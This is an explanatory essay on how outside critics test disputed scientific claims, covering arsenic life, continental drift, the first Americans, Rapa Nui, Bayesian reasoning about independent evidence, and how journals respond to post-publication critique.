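Weber's critics had to build their own detectors, but in a later dispute over a bacterium, outsiders could ask for a sample of the organism. In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a researcher with NASA funding, and eleven colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that a microbe from Mono Lake in California could grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA as phosphate. Arsenic forms a similar compound, arsenate, which is poisonous partly because it can take the place of phosphate in cells. The microbe, strain GFAJ-1, multiplied in a liquid with a lot of arsenate and no added phosphate, but hardly grew when the team left out the arsenate too. Its DNA also appeared to contain arsenic. NASA called a press conference about a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life.

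Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, wrote a critique two days after the paper appeared. In *Arsenic-associated bacteria (NASA's claims)* (2010), on her blog RRResearch, she pointed out that the liquid was not free of phosphate. Impurities in the ingredients supplied about 3.1 micromoles per litre, or 1.9 × 10^15 atoms of phosphorus per millilitre. She estimated that a starved cell needs about 2 × 10^7 atoms:

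(1.9 × 10^15) ÷ (2 × 10^7) = 9.5 × 10^7 cells per millilitre

The team had reported 2 to 3 × 10^7 cells, so the impurities could have fed all of them.

Redfield also criticised the handling of the DNA. The team had separated it from other molecules in a slab of gel, cut out the slice that held it, and analysed the whole slice. Laboratories normally extract the DNA from the gel and wash it, which takes about ten minutes. Without that step, the arsenic could have been left over from the liquid in which the cells grew. As an obvious control, she suggested mixing ordinary bacteria with arsenate, purifying their DNA in the same way, and checking whether it also seemed to contain arsenic.

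*Science* printed eight critical comments, including one by Redfield, with the team's reply, *Response to Comments on "A Bacterium That Can Grow Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus"* (Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues, 2011). The team made one very good point. They had prepared the liquids for each experiment from a single batch, so the cells without arsenate had the same phosphate impurities and still failed to grow. Redfield's arithmetic could not explain this. They also calculated that a cell needs phosphorus equal to at least 0.13 per cent of its dry weight, and their arsenate-grown cells had only 0.019 per cent. Redfield had already noted that these cells seemed to be full of a waxy storage material, which adds weight but no phosphorus. Chemists objected that arsenic bonds in DNA would break almost instantly in water. The team replied that the measurements came from small molecules and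 might not apply to large ones. They conceded that no single line of their evidence was enough, but saw no plausible alternative that explained all of it.

### The two repetitions of 2012

Redfield did not think the claim was likely enough to deserve other scientists' time, but it had received so much publicity that she decided to test it herself. In Scientific American's *From the Shadows to the Spotlight to the Dustbin*, she announced in advance that she would test whether arsenate helped the cells grow when phosphate was scarce and whether their DNA contained arsenic. She expected both answers to be no. She ruled out trying to grow the cells with no phosphate at all, because their failure to grow "wouldn't be very compelling".

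*Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of this work, which Redfield carried out with a group at Princeton University. The original team supplied the strain, and a genetic test confirmed its identity. The cells would not grow in liquid made to the published recipe, even with plenty of phosphate, until the group added a small amount of glutamate, an amino acid. They then grew equally well with and without arsenate, and how much they grew depended on the amount of phosphate. The group could not say for certain why the original cells had seemed to need arsenate. They suggested that the original team's arsenate contained an impurity that had the same effect as glutamate, but they had no sample of that arsenate to test.

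Their DNA results were much stronger. They grew cells in the same four combinations of high and low arsenate and phosphate as the original team. After a first purification, the DNA from cells grown with arsenate and little phosphate contained about as much arsenate as the original team had found. Three washes with water removed most of this arsenate. The group then spun the DNA in a dense salt solution to separate it from any remaining impurities, and looked for arsenate with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. If arsenic had replaced about 4 per cent of the phosphorus in the DNA, as the group inferred from the original measurements, the sample with the most DNA should have given a reading of about 122,000. It gave 373, and pure water gave 329.

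Julia Vorholt's group in Zurich did the test that Redfield had avoided. *GFAJ-1 is an arsenate-resistant, phosphate-dependent organism* (2012) reported that the microbe grew with 1.7 micromoles of phosphate per litre, even in a high concentration of arsenate. It could not grow in liquid containing arsenate with less than 0.3 micromoles of phosphate per litre. The group found no arsenic in the microbe's DNA and related molecules, though its method could not detect arsenic below one part per thousand of the phosphorus. The group found a few compounds of arsenic and sugar, but these also formed without cells.

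Wolfe-Simon still defended the idea. She told *Nature*, in a report reprinted as Scientific American's *Notorious Arsenic-Tolerant Bacterium Needs Phosphorus After All*, that the cells might take in a very small amount of arsenate, which could be hard to detect and unstable once the cells were opened. Neither study could rule this out. But the 2010 claim caused excitement because it suggested that arsenic could reduce the microbe's need for phosphorus, and a trace too small to detect would not do that.

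### The retraction

*Science* retracted the paper in July 2025, thirteen years after these studies. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the editors did not suspect fraud. In 2012 they initiated retractions only for manipulated data, but they now also retract a paper if its experiments do not support its key conclusions. Most of the authors signed a letter objecting to the retraction. They stood by their data and argued that disputes about interpretation are a normal part of science.

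The retraction notice did not describe the error. In a separate blog post, the editors attributed it to contamination of DNA that the team had not purified enough. Ariel Anbar, a co-author, said that the journal had never shown the team this explanation and that they had answered the same criticism in 2011. He also said that the 2012 studies had not faithfully reproduced the team's conditions.

The word "contamination" referred to two problems. David Sanders, a biologist who had long called for the retraction, meant phosphate in the arsenate that the team fed to the cells. The team had tested its arsenate and found no detectable phosphorus. The editors meant arsenate left on the DNA. The team had answered in 2011 that its procedure should have removed this arsenate, and a year later Reaves and colleagues showed that washing removed most of it from DNA prepared in a similar way. A retraction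 notice that described this experiment would have been more useful than one that only cited changed standards.

The retraction attached a warning to a paper with 326 citations, which may help readers who don't know about the 2012 studies, but it added no new evidence. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* in 2010, supported the retraction because papers that are clearly wrong waste other scientists' effort. He also asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments in the years since. Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) reports that Martyn Poliakoff, a chemist at the University of Nottingham, wondered whether the journal should have left the paper in place with a "health warning". Leaving it in place would have been better if the warning had named the error and cited the studies that found it. Anbar has since conceded that the paper was "a little fuzzy", which let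 publicity staff, the media and some of the authors push the story too far.

### When a failed repetition counts

Anbar's complaint about the 2012 studies shows why both sides should agree on materials and conditions before the test. Reaves and colleagues used the original strain, but they had to add glutamate, and their cells then divided every two or three hours instead of every twelve or more. A defender can blame the result on any such difference. An AI developer can do the same when an outside tester runs its model in a different harness and gets a lower score. Weber's critics eventually dealt with this problem by building a close copy of his detector. Kafka and Schnupp's detector was more like Weber's than any other, so they published their negative result in 1978, even though most physicists had made up their minds years earlier.

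Both sides also need to agree beforehand on what result would count against the claim. Redfield announced her tests in advance, but Wolfe-Simon and colleagues had written in 2011 that their data could not show exactly how much arsenic the DNA contained. Because they had not committed to a figure, they could claim a smaller amount when the tests found nothing. Experimenters who report a positive result likewise need to set their threshold before seeing the data. Garwin and his colleague James Levine used a computer simulation to show that adjusting it afterwards can produce a gravitational-wave signal from pure noise.

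The repetition must also have enough statistical power, meaning a high probability of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose, ignoring noise, that seven gravitational waves a day really did shake Weber's bars, arriving at random. An equally sensitive second detector would have a probability of e^(−7), or about 1 in 1,100, of registering nothing all day, so a silent day would be strong evidence against Weber. But if the second detector could register only one wave in ten, it would average 0.7 a day. The probability of a silent day would then be e^(−0.7), or about 50 per cent, so one would provide almost no evidence against him. The weaker detector would need ten silent days to provide the same evidence as one silent day from the better one.

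Finally, the experimenters need a positive control, a test on something that everyone agrees should produce a result, to show that their equipment and technique could have detected the effect. In Zurich, the cultures that grew with a little phosphate and a lot of arsenate served this purpose. They showed that neither the arsenate nor poor technique had stopped the other cultures from growing, which made that failure to grow convincing evidence. Cold fusion never had such a control, because there was no electrolytic cell that everyone agreed worked.

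A positive control is hardest to find when the claim is about something entirely new. Reaves and colleagues could test their mass spectrometer on ordinary arsenate, but they had no samples of DNA building blocks that contained arsenic, so they had to assume that such building blocks would behave much like the normal ones. Franklin argues in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the substitute signal is clearly adequate in most physics experiments, and that the search for gravitational waves was an unusual case.

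## Bringing a different kind of evidence

A critic who reanalyses data or repeats an experiment still works with the kind of evidence the dominant programme chose. If that kind of evidence cannot settle the question, checking it more carefully won't help. Several large reversals came from specialists who used other kinds of evidence, including the magnetism of old lava, seaweed and footprints from the Ice Age, and DNA from a museum's collection of human remains.

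### Continental drift

Until the late 1960s most geologists believed that the continents had always been where they are now. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had argued since 1912 that they were once joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of oceans, and to signs of ancient climates that did not fit the continents' present latitudes, such as glacial deposits in India.

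In 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis defended fixed continents against the fossil evidence by proposing that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and later sunk. The historian Oreskes points out in *Continental Drift* that the only evidence for these links was the fossils they were meant to explain. American geologists widely accepted the links anyway, and could then explain any new matching fossil by proposing another sunken isthmus.

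Wegener also lacked a convincing force to move the continents. He suggested tides and the Earth's rotation, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys soon showed that these were inadequate. Oreskes calls false the common explanation that geologists rejected drift for this reason, because by the late 1920s Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents in the hot rock below the crust carried the continents along, which is close to the modern view. She puts more weight on American geologists' distrust of grand theories and their commitment to a successful model of how the crust floats, which drift would have contradicted. The geophysicist Edward Irving gave the missing mechanism a larger role, and his paper *The role of latitude in mobilism debates* describes it as casting a pall over the whole discussion. But as a graduate student in the early 1950s, he decided that it mattered more whether anyone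 could measure the movement.

Rock magnetism made this possible. When lava cools, its iron minerals become magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and can keep that direction for hundreds of millions of years. Averaged over thousands of years, the field resembles that of a bar magnet lying along the Earth's axis. A compass needle free to tilt would lie flat at the equator and point straight down at the north pole. In between, its tilt, or inclination I, depends on the latitude λ:

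tan I = 2 tan λ

The inclination of old lava therefore gives the latitude at which it cooled.

In 1951 Irving planned a test on India. From ancient climates, Wegener and Wladimir Köppen had estimated that India had moved about 49 degrees north and turned about 30 degrees anticlockwise in the past 65 million years. The Indian Geological Survey sent Irving lava of that age from seven places, at an average latitude of 19° N. Its average inclination was −56 degrees, where the minus sign means that it pointed upwards, as it would in the southern hemisphere:

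tan λ = ½ × tan(−56°) ≈ −0.74, so λ ≈ −36.5°

Irving gave the result as 36 degrees south, plus or minus 10 degrees. India had apparently moved northward by 36 + 19 = 55 degrees, or about 6,000 kilometres. The compass direction of the magnetism also implied that India had turned about 30 degrees anticlockwise. Both figures agreed with estimates not based on magnetism. Irving did not publish immediately, and recalled that the only other person convinced was the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had promoted the project.

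One alternative was that the Earth's whole surface had shifted relative to the poles, without the continents moving relative to one another. Geophysicists at first found this idea, called polar wandering, easier to accept. But if it were the full explanation, rocks of the same age from every continent should point to the same ancient pole, and the poles for successive ages should form a single path. By about 1956 the British groups knew that North America's path lay to the west of Europe's, as would be expected if the Atlantic had once not existed. Australia's path approached the present pole from the opposite side. Irving also used the European path to work out where India and Australia would have been 300 to 250 million years ago if the continents were fixed. This put both at low latitudes, yet both have glacial deposits of that age, and Australia's own rocks gave a latitude of 70° S.

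Most geologists remained unconvinced. The methods were unfamiliar, and Irving remembered experts declaring the results wrong as late as the mid-1960s. Evidence from the sea floor changed their minds.

In the early 1960s Harry Hess of Princeton University, inspired by the magnetic results, revived Holmes's idea, proposing that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. Other researchers had found that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. If both were true, the sea floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism parallel to each ridge. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geologist, realised this, but two journals rejected the idea as too speculative, according to the Government of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. In September 1963 *Nature* published essentially the same hypothesis by two British scientists, Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic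 anomalies over oceanic ridges*.

They had little evidence for it. *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* (Vine, 1966) listed the facts that the idea had left unexplained. The best-known stripes, in the north-east Pacific, did not seem to run parallel to any ridge. Over the crests of known ridges, researchers could match only the central stripe from one ship's track to the next. The stripes also changed character further from the ridge. A 1963 survey of the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, dealt with the most serious problem, the failure to find matching stripes. The US Naval Oceanographic Office flew 58 parallel courses across the ridge, and the resulting map, about 400 kilometres on each side, showed stripes parallel to the ridge and symmetrical about it.

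The widths of the stripes provided another test. Geologists had used the radioactive decay of potassium to argon to date the most recent reversals in lava on land, and the latest was about 700,000 years old. A ridge spreading by 1 centimetre a year on each side should therefore have a central stripe about 14 kilometres wide, and one spreading by 4.4 centimetres a year on each side should have a stripe about 62 kilometres wide. Vine chose a single spreading rate for each ridge and got a good match to the stripes of the past 4 million years in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans.

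Using an earlier list of magnetic reversals, Vine had found that a ridge off Vancouver Island seemed to spread very erratically. This was because the list lacked a brief reversal, which other researchers then found in rocks on land and, separately, in cores of deep-sea mud. Vine remarked that he and his colleague could have predicted the missing reversal if they had had more faith in steady spreading. The spreading rate at the Reykjanes Ridge could also be checked without magnetism. The ocean there extends about 600 kilometres on each side of the ridge, and the age of volcanic rocks in Scotland and Greenland suggested that it had begun to open about 60 million years ago. This gives an average of 1 centimetre a year on each side, close to the rate calculated from the magnetic stripes.

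By 1966 most ocean geophysicists accepted that the sea floor spreads, and by the late 1970s nearly all geologists accepted that continents move. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* mentions American critics who still cited an argument by Jeffreys as "fatal" in 1974. The small rock-magnetism groups had reached the right answer by the end of the 1950s, but they did not convince the field by themselves. The sea-floor evidence came from large, well-funded programmes, and the US Navy paid for much of it for military reasons.

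### The first Americans

For decades most archaeologists believed that the first Americans were the Clovis people, named after a town in New Mexico and known for their stone spear points. They thought these people had arrived about 13,000 years ago by walking south from Alaska through a gap between two ice sheets.

Monte Verde, a site beside a creek in southern Chile, did not fit the theory that the Clovis people were the first in the Americas. A layer of peat had sealed it from the air and preserved things that normally rot. From the 1970s onwards, Tom Dillehay and his team found wooden tools, hearths, potatoes, seaweed, animal hide, human footprints and the remains of huts. Radiocarbon dates put the camp at about 14,500 years old, more than 1,500 years older than the earliest known Clovis sites, which are thousands of kilometres to the north. Most specialists came to accept this date after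 1997.

*A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization* (Surovell, 2026) rejects the older date and argues that the camp is only 8,200 to 4,200 years old. Surovell and his colleagues call their work the first independent investigation of the site in nearly fifty years. Live Science reports that logging and flooding had destroyed the camp more than three decades earlier, so they took samples from the land nearby. They argue that an eruption covered the area with ash about 11,000 years ago and that the creek then cut down through the ash and the older sediment beneath it. The camp stood on the low ground this created, so it must be younger than the ash. They suggest that the old radiocarbon dates came from ancient wood that washed out of the banks and settled among much younger tools, and wood and charcoal from the area did prove to be 13,400 to 16,500 years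 old.

Waters, Halligan and colleagues (2026), in *Geoarchaeological Assessment of the Suggested Middle Holocene Age for Monte Verde II*, answered this using the challengers' own data. The same ash also lies near the top of a lower terrace, so the creek must have cut down to that level before the eruption. The challengers had dated sand from near the creek's present level by measuring when sunlight last reached the grains. Two samples were about 18,100 and 14,300 years old, so the creek had cut down almost to its present level by the time people were supposed to have camped there.

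In a letter published alongside, Dillehay's team wrote that there was no such ash beneath the camp, and that one of the layers the challengers had identified as ash was a fungal deposit. The team also cited chewed wads of seaweed and other plants from the camp, dated to between 14,200 and 14,300 years ago. Surovell suggested to The Debrief, a science news site, that old wood can wash out of a creek bank and later people can reuse it. The seaweed is the hardest evidence for him to explain, because Monte Verde is about 58 kilometres from the Pacific coast, so somebody must have carried it there.

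The Waters group was less independent than the Chilean newspaper Semanario Local suggested when it described the group as having no previous connection with the excavators. One of the group's six members, Loren Davis, also signed the excavators' letter, and the group relied on the excavators' supporting material for its doubts about the chemistry of the ash. But its argument about the terraces doesn't depend on this connection, because anyone can check it against the challengers' published data.

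The Debrief's *14,500-Year-Old Evidence of Human Presence in South America* reports that Dillehay accused the challengers of being "driven 100% by ideological bias" because they had spent their careers defending the Clovis-first theory. But their motives don't affect where the ash lies. In August 2026 the excavators and another group published fuller rebuttals in the journal *PaleoAmerica*. *Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Surovell called for more work by independent researchers and said he had seen no criticism that undermined his central conclusions. He is right that such a famous site needed an outside check long ago, but the evidence for the older date is still much stronger.

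Even if Monte Verde turned out to be young, the Clovis-first account would still conflict with genetic evidence, which the archaeologist David Meltzer and five geneticists summarised in another letter published with that of Waters and colleagues. Geneticists can estimate when two groups separated by counting the mutations that have built up since. The northern and southern branches of Native Americans split about 15,700 years ago, with a plausible range of 14,600 to 17,500. No member of the southern branch, living or ancient, has turned up north of the former ice sheets, so the split probably happened south of them. Human DNA from fossilised faeces in an Oregon cave is about 14,600 years old. The inland route also seems to have opened too late. Bison north and south of the ice remained genetically separate until about 13,000 years ago, and animal DNA appears in lake mud from the middle of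 the route only after about 12,600. Like the DNA evidence on Greenberg's Amerind languages, these dates do not depend on the archaeologists' own methods, so an error about the ash at Monte Verde would not affect them.

Footprints at White Sands in New Mexico may be much older. In 2021 researchers announced that seeds found around the prints were about 21,000 to 23,000 years old. The Scientist's *Ancient Human Footprints in New Mexico Dated to Ice Age* noted that ice sheets probably blocked the way south at that time.

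The critics' main objection was that the seeds came from a water plant. As USGS's *Study confirms age of oldest fossil human footprints in North America* explains, such plants can absorb ancient carbon dissolved in the water, which makes them look too old. Radiocarbon has a half-life of 5,730 years, and carbon from ancient rock has none left. To make a plant that died 13,000 years ago look 22,000 years old, the ancient carbon would have to hide 9,000 years of age. Ignoring finer corrections, its share of the plant's carbon would have to be:

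1 − ½^(9,000 ÷ 5,730) ≈ 0.66

Two-thirds is a lot, but some desert springs are rich in ancient carbon, so the critics were right to want another test.

In 2023 the US Geological Survey team reported dates for conifer pollen, because trees take their carbon from the air. It also dated quartz grains by their last exposure to light, a method that does not involve carbon. Both methods supported the original ages. According to ZME Science, some critics then objected that the pollen had not come from the same layers as the prints. *Paleolake geochronology supports Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) age for human tracks* (Holliday, Windingstad and colleagues, 2025) reports dates for mud from the ancient wetland, which two laboratories placed between 20,700 and 22,400 years ago.

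The Jerusalem Post reported 55 consistent radiocarbon dates from three laboratories. Vance Holliday told the newspaper that it would be "serendipity in the extreme" for them all to be wrong. That would be true only if their errors were independent. Fifty-five dates from seeds alone could all be too old for the same reason. The mud may contain the remains of water plants, so it could share some of the seeds' problem. Pollen avoids this problem, although water can wash old pollen into younger mud. Quartz avoids it completely. The agreement between these materials is therefore more impressive than the number of dates. Holliday's study was not completely independent of the original claim, since he had also co-written the 2021 paper.

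*DNA Puts Humans in the Americas at the Height of the Last* (Lee, 2026) describes a University of Kansas review of the genetic evidence, which points to an arrival no earlier than 21,000 years ago. That is hard to reconcile with the oldest White Sands dates, but the people who made the earliest prints may have left no descendants. Few archaeologists still defend the Clovis-first account, but the field disagrees on whether people arrived about 16,000 years ago or several thousand years earlier.

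### The collapse of Rapa Nui

In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond used Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, as an example of a society that destroyed itself by overusing its resources. Polynesian settlers had found an island covered in palms. By the time the first Europeans arrived in 1722, the forest was almost gone. Diamond argued that the islanders had cut it down for fuel, for farmland and to move their giant statues. In his account, the soil then eroded, food ran short, and war and hunger reduced a population of perhaps 15,000 or more to a few thousand.

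Diamond had good evidence for much of this. Pollen in the island's lake beds shows the forest disappearing, and the islanders' own traditions describe war and famine. He did not think the islanders were unusually foolish. He argued that forests grow back slowly on small, dry, cool and remote islands, so the same behaviour did more damage there than elsewhere in the Pacific. He also described the slave raids and epidemics of the nineteenth century.

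The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo agreed that the forest had vanished but doubted that the population had collapsed as a result. They dated the first settlement to about 1200, centuries later than most earlier estimates, which left less time for the population to grow. They blamed much of the deforestation on rats that had come with the settlers and eaten the palm nuts. They also argued that the supposed spearheads scattered over the island were mostly everyday tools, and that the population had never been much larger than the few thousand people Europeans found. Diamond replied that the same rats lived on other Pacific islands that had kept their forests, and that people had clearly cut and burned the palms. The size of the population was harder to determine, because estimates based on houses and gardens differed several-fold.

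DNA offered a separate way to estimate it. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a Paris museum. The remains dated to between 1670 and 1950, according to The Hindu's *Rapa Nui genomes restore the real history of an old, troubled people*.

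A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations. In a simple model with N people, all of whom can have children, two copies of a gene have a 1/(2N) chance of coming from the same copy in the previous generation. If N falls from 15,000 to 3,000, this chance rises from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 6,000, so the survivors' descendants are more likely to share recent ancestors. Because each generation reshuffles the chromosomes, people share longer unbroken stretches of DNA from recent ancestors than from older ones. Geneticists can use the lengths of these stretches to estimate the size of the population at different times.

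The genomes showed a bottleneck around 1300, which could simply reflect a small number of founders. The population then grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the islanders, according to Nature Asia's summary. When the team simulated the severe crash in the 1600s that Diamond's theory required, the results did not fit the genomes. The team also found that the islanders had some Native American ancestry, which it dated to between 1250 and 1430, long before Europeans reached the island.

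The lead author, Víctor Moreno-Mayar, concluded in a University of Copenhagen statement (2024) that "we can put those ideas to rest now". His conclusion is reasonable for a severe population crash, but 15 genomes might not reveal a shorter or milder decline. DNA also cannot show who destroyed the forest or whether people went hungry. Diamond's account of the deforestation may still be largely right, but the evidence is now strongly against his claim that it led to a population collapse before Europeans arrived.

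### Independent and shared errors

The DNA evidence adds so much to the archaeologists' case because a mistake in counting old gardens would not cause a matching mistake in the genomes. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a claim starts at even odds, and that a test gives a contrary result with probability 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. After one contrary result, the probability that the claim is true is:

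(0.5 × 0.16) ÷ (0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 16.7%

If a second, independent test also gives a contrary result, its probabilities multiply those of the first, giving 0.16² = 0.0256 and 0.8² = 0.64:

(0.5 × 0.0256) ÷ (0.5 × 0.0256 + 0.5 × 0.64) = 0.0128 ÷ 0.3328 ≈ 3.8%

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the second test merely repeats any error in the first, for example because both laboratories use the same faulty detector. In that case it gives the same result as the first whether the claim is true or not. Once the first result is contrary, the probability of a second contrary result is:

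- if the claim is true, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58
- if the claim is false, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

The probability that the claim is true is then:

(0.5 × 0.16 × 0.58) ÷ (0.5 × 0.16 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.0464 ÷ 0.4064 ≈ 11.4%

This is about three times the figure for two independent results. It is also higher than 10.3 per cent, the average of 16.7 and 3.8, because agreement between the tests suggests copying. Two contrary results have a probability of 0.48 if the second copies the first and 0.3328 if it does not. Seeing both raises the probability of copying from 50 per cent to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.3328), or about 59 per cent. If copying is certain, the claim's probability stays at 16.7 per cent however many more tests agree. The same problem can arise when several auditors share funding or social ties with the AI developers they assess.

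Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that a reading from a new instrument is not always better than another reading from the old one. In their model in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002), an instrument is either reliable or gives random answers unrelated to the truth, and the experimenter doesn't know which.

Suppose each instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, a random one gives a contrary result 20 per cent of the time, and the claim again starts at even odds. The table compares two contrary results from one instrument with one contrary result from each of two instruments.

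| | Probability if claim is false | Probability if claim is true | Claim left at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instrument, used twice | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 | 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 | 12.1% |
| Two instruments, used once each | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.1296 | (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.0256 | 16.5% |

Here, using one instrument twice gives stronger evidence against the claim. A random instrument would rarely give the less likely answer twice in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable. If *r* is the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the chance that a random one gives a contrary result, one instrument used twice gives stronger evidence whenever 2a + r ÷ (1 − r) is less than 1. In the example, that sum is 0.65.

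But many bad instruments are consistently wrong. If a lake is full of ancient carbon, every water plant in it will look too old. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, therefore replaced the random instruments with biased ones and found that variety helped again, with some exceptions when the sources were only partly independent. In the example, suppose that an unreliable instrument has a 20 per cent chance of always giving a contrary result and an 80 per cent chance of never giving one. A contrary result then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 if it is false. One such result lowers the claim's probability to 0.16 ÷ 0.52, or 30.8 per cent. A second from the same instrument doesn't change that figure, but one from another instrument lowers it to 16.5 per cent.

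The same reasoning applies to research groups. *Formal Models of Inference*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), treats repeated studies by one group as readings from a single instrument, because they all depend on that group's reliability. A critic who suspects random error can learn a lot by asking the group to repeat its measurement, but if the critic suspects a constant bias, somebody else needs to use a different method, as the White Sands researchers did when they dated quartz as well as seeds.

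## How outside critics get heard, and what happens to the claim

In the early 1950s Edward Irving used lava samples to reach the right conclusion about India's drift, but by his own account he convinced only one other person. Specialists have to think a critic is worth answering before the evidence can persuade them. The criticism also has to reach the people who rely on the original claim, and it often doesn't.

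### Gaining standing

The AIDS activists of the 1980s in the United States had little standing as critics at first, since most had no scientific training. They objected to the design of clinical trials, which test whether a treatment works in patients. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) traces how they became voting members of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

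Members of the AIDS activist group ACT UP began by learning the researchers' vocabulary. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for the group. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to the researchers, but said that Harrington later became an important contributor.

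The researchers wanted trial participants who were as alike as possible and had taken no other drugs, so that nothing else could explain a difference in results. This rule excluded Terry Sutton, who hoped a new drug would stop a viral infection from blinding him, because he had already taken another drug for it. The activists argued that such rules spoiled the data they were meant to protect. Some patients with a fatal disease lied about their medical history to get into a trial, or secretly took other medicines during it, so participants could differ in ways the researchers didn't know about. Results from a narrow group might also not apply to the people who would later take the drug.

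Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale University, had described the underlying dispute in 1983. He contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the untidiness of ordinary medicine to answer the questions doctors face. The activists gained allies among doctors and statisticians by taking the pragmatic side of this existing argument. They won broader entry rules, more varied participants and permission for participants to take other medicines.

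They also had leverage that most critics lack. More than a thousand people joined each of their demonstrations at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and the NIH in 1990, and researchers needed patients who would enrol in trials and follow the rules. Thomas Herndon, the graduate student who checked the figures on public debt, had a spreadsheet but no such leverage. Epstein considers medicine more open to outside influence than most sciences, so the case doesn't show that anyone who learns the vocabulary will get a hearing.

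Some leading activists later moved back towards stricter trials, which annoyed others who thought they had grown too close to the researchers. But by then hope of a quick cure had faded and the benefits of the existing drugs were in dispute. The activists needed firm answers, and the researchers had been right that loose trials make these harder to get.

What Harrington had acquired can be described as interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field's work competently with the people who do it. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the gravitational-wave dispute, and his colleague Robert Evans distinguished this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Collins has interactional expertise in gravitational waves. According to a book review in American Scientist, he can discuss them well enough to pass for an expert,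 but he cannot do the experiments or work through the mathematics. Interactional expertise may be enough to spot a trial rule that defeats its own purpose, but a critic who wants to build a rival detector needs contributory expertise.

Even people with contributory expertise can go unheard. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists penned sheep on fenced plots to test a mineral that might reduce the contamination. They ignored local farmers' warnings that hill sheep do badly in pens, then abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Collins and Evans re-examined this episode, which the sociologist Brian Wynne had first studied, and argued that the farmers deserved a hearing because they knew about sheep, not because they were members of the public. Their paper challenged the idea that giving ordinary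 citizens more say would by itself solve the problems of using science in policy.

### What journals allow

The obvious place to criticise a claim is the journal that published it. For *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) checked the rules of 330 journals. They chose the 15 with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often authors cite a journal) in each of 22 disciplines. Only 207, or 63 per cent, accepted letters, commentaries or online comments criticising their articles, including all 15 journals in clinical medicine but only two in mathematics. Of the 123 that took no criticism, 83 belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines say that journals must allow such debate.

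Where journals stated limits, critics had a median of 1,000 words and 12 weeks to submit. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two. A 175-word letter could just about fit Rosie Redfield's arithmetic about phosphate in the arsenic-life experiment, but not the case against Reinhart and Rogoff's debt figures, which also came three years after their paper. Many journals stated no deadline, though, and some of the strictest also took online comments under looser rules.

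Hardwicke and colleagues then looked at 2,066 articles from 2018 in the journals that did accept criticism. Only 39 of these, or 1.9 per cent, had a link to a published critique. Of the 58 critiques, 51 contained no new data or analysis. One likely reason is that only three of the 58 concerned an article that stated its data were available, and without the data a critic can do little more than argue about design and interpretation.

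The original authors replied to 44 of the critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions stood. Two critiques led to a correction. The survey did not judge who had the better argument, so we can't tell from these figures whether the authors were stubborn or most of the critics were wrong. It also left out criticism on blogs and independent comment sites, where critics face no word limit or deadline. Redfield, for example, posted her first critique on her own blog within two days.

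### What a rebuttal does to citations

A published rebuttal may go unread. In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn, fisheries scientists at the University of Washington, tracked citations of seven well-known papers about fish stocks that other scientists had rebutted. *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) notes that all seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. According to F1000's *Rebut this* (2011), the originals had been cited 2,982 times, an average of 426 each, and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, an average of about 13. Allowing for age, the originals received 17 times as many citations a year. The rebuttals had no visible effect on how often scientists cited the originals, and 95 per cent of the citations that ignored a rebuttal accepted the original claim. Among papers that cited both sides, 8 per cent treated the rebuttal as if it agreed with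 the original.

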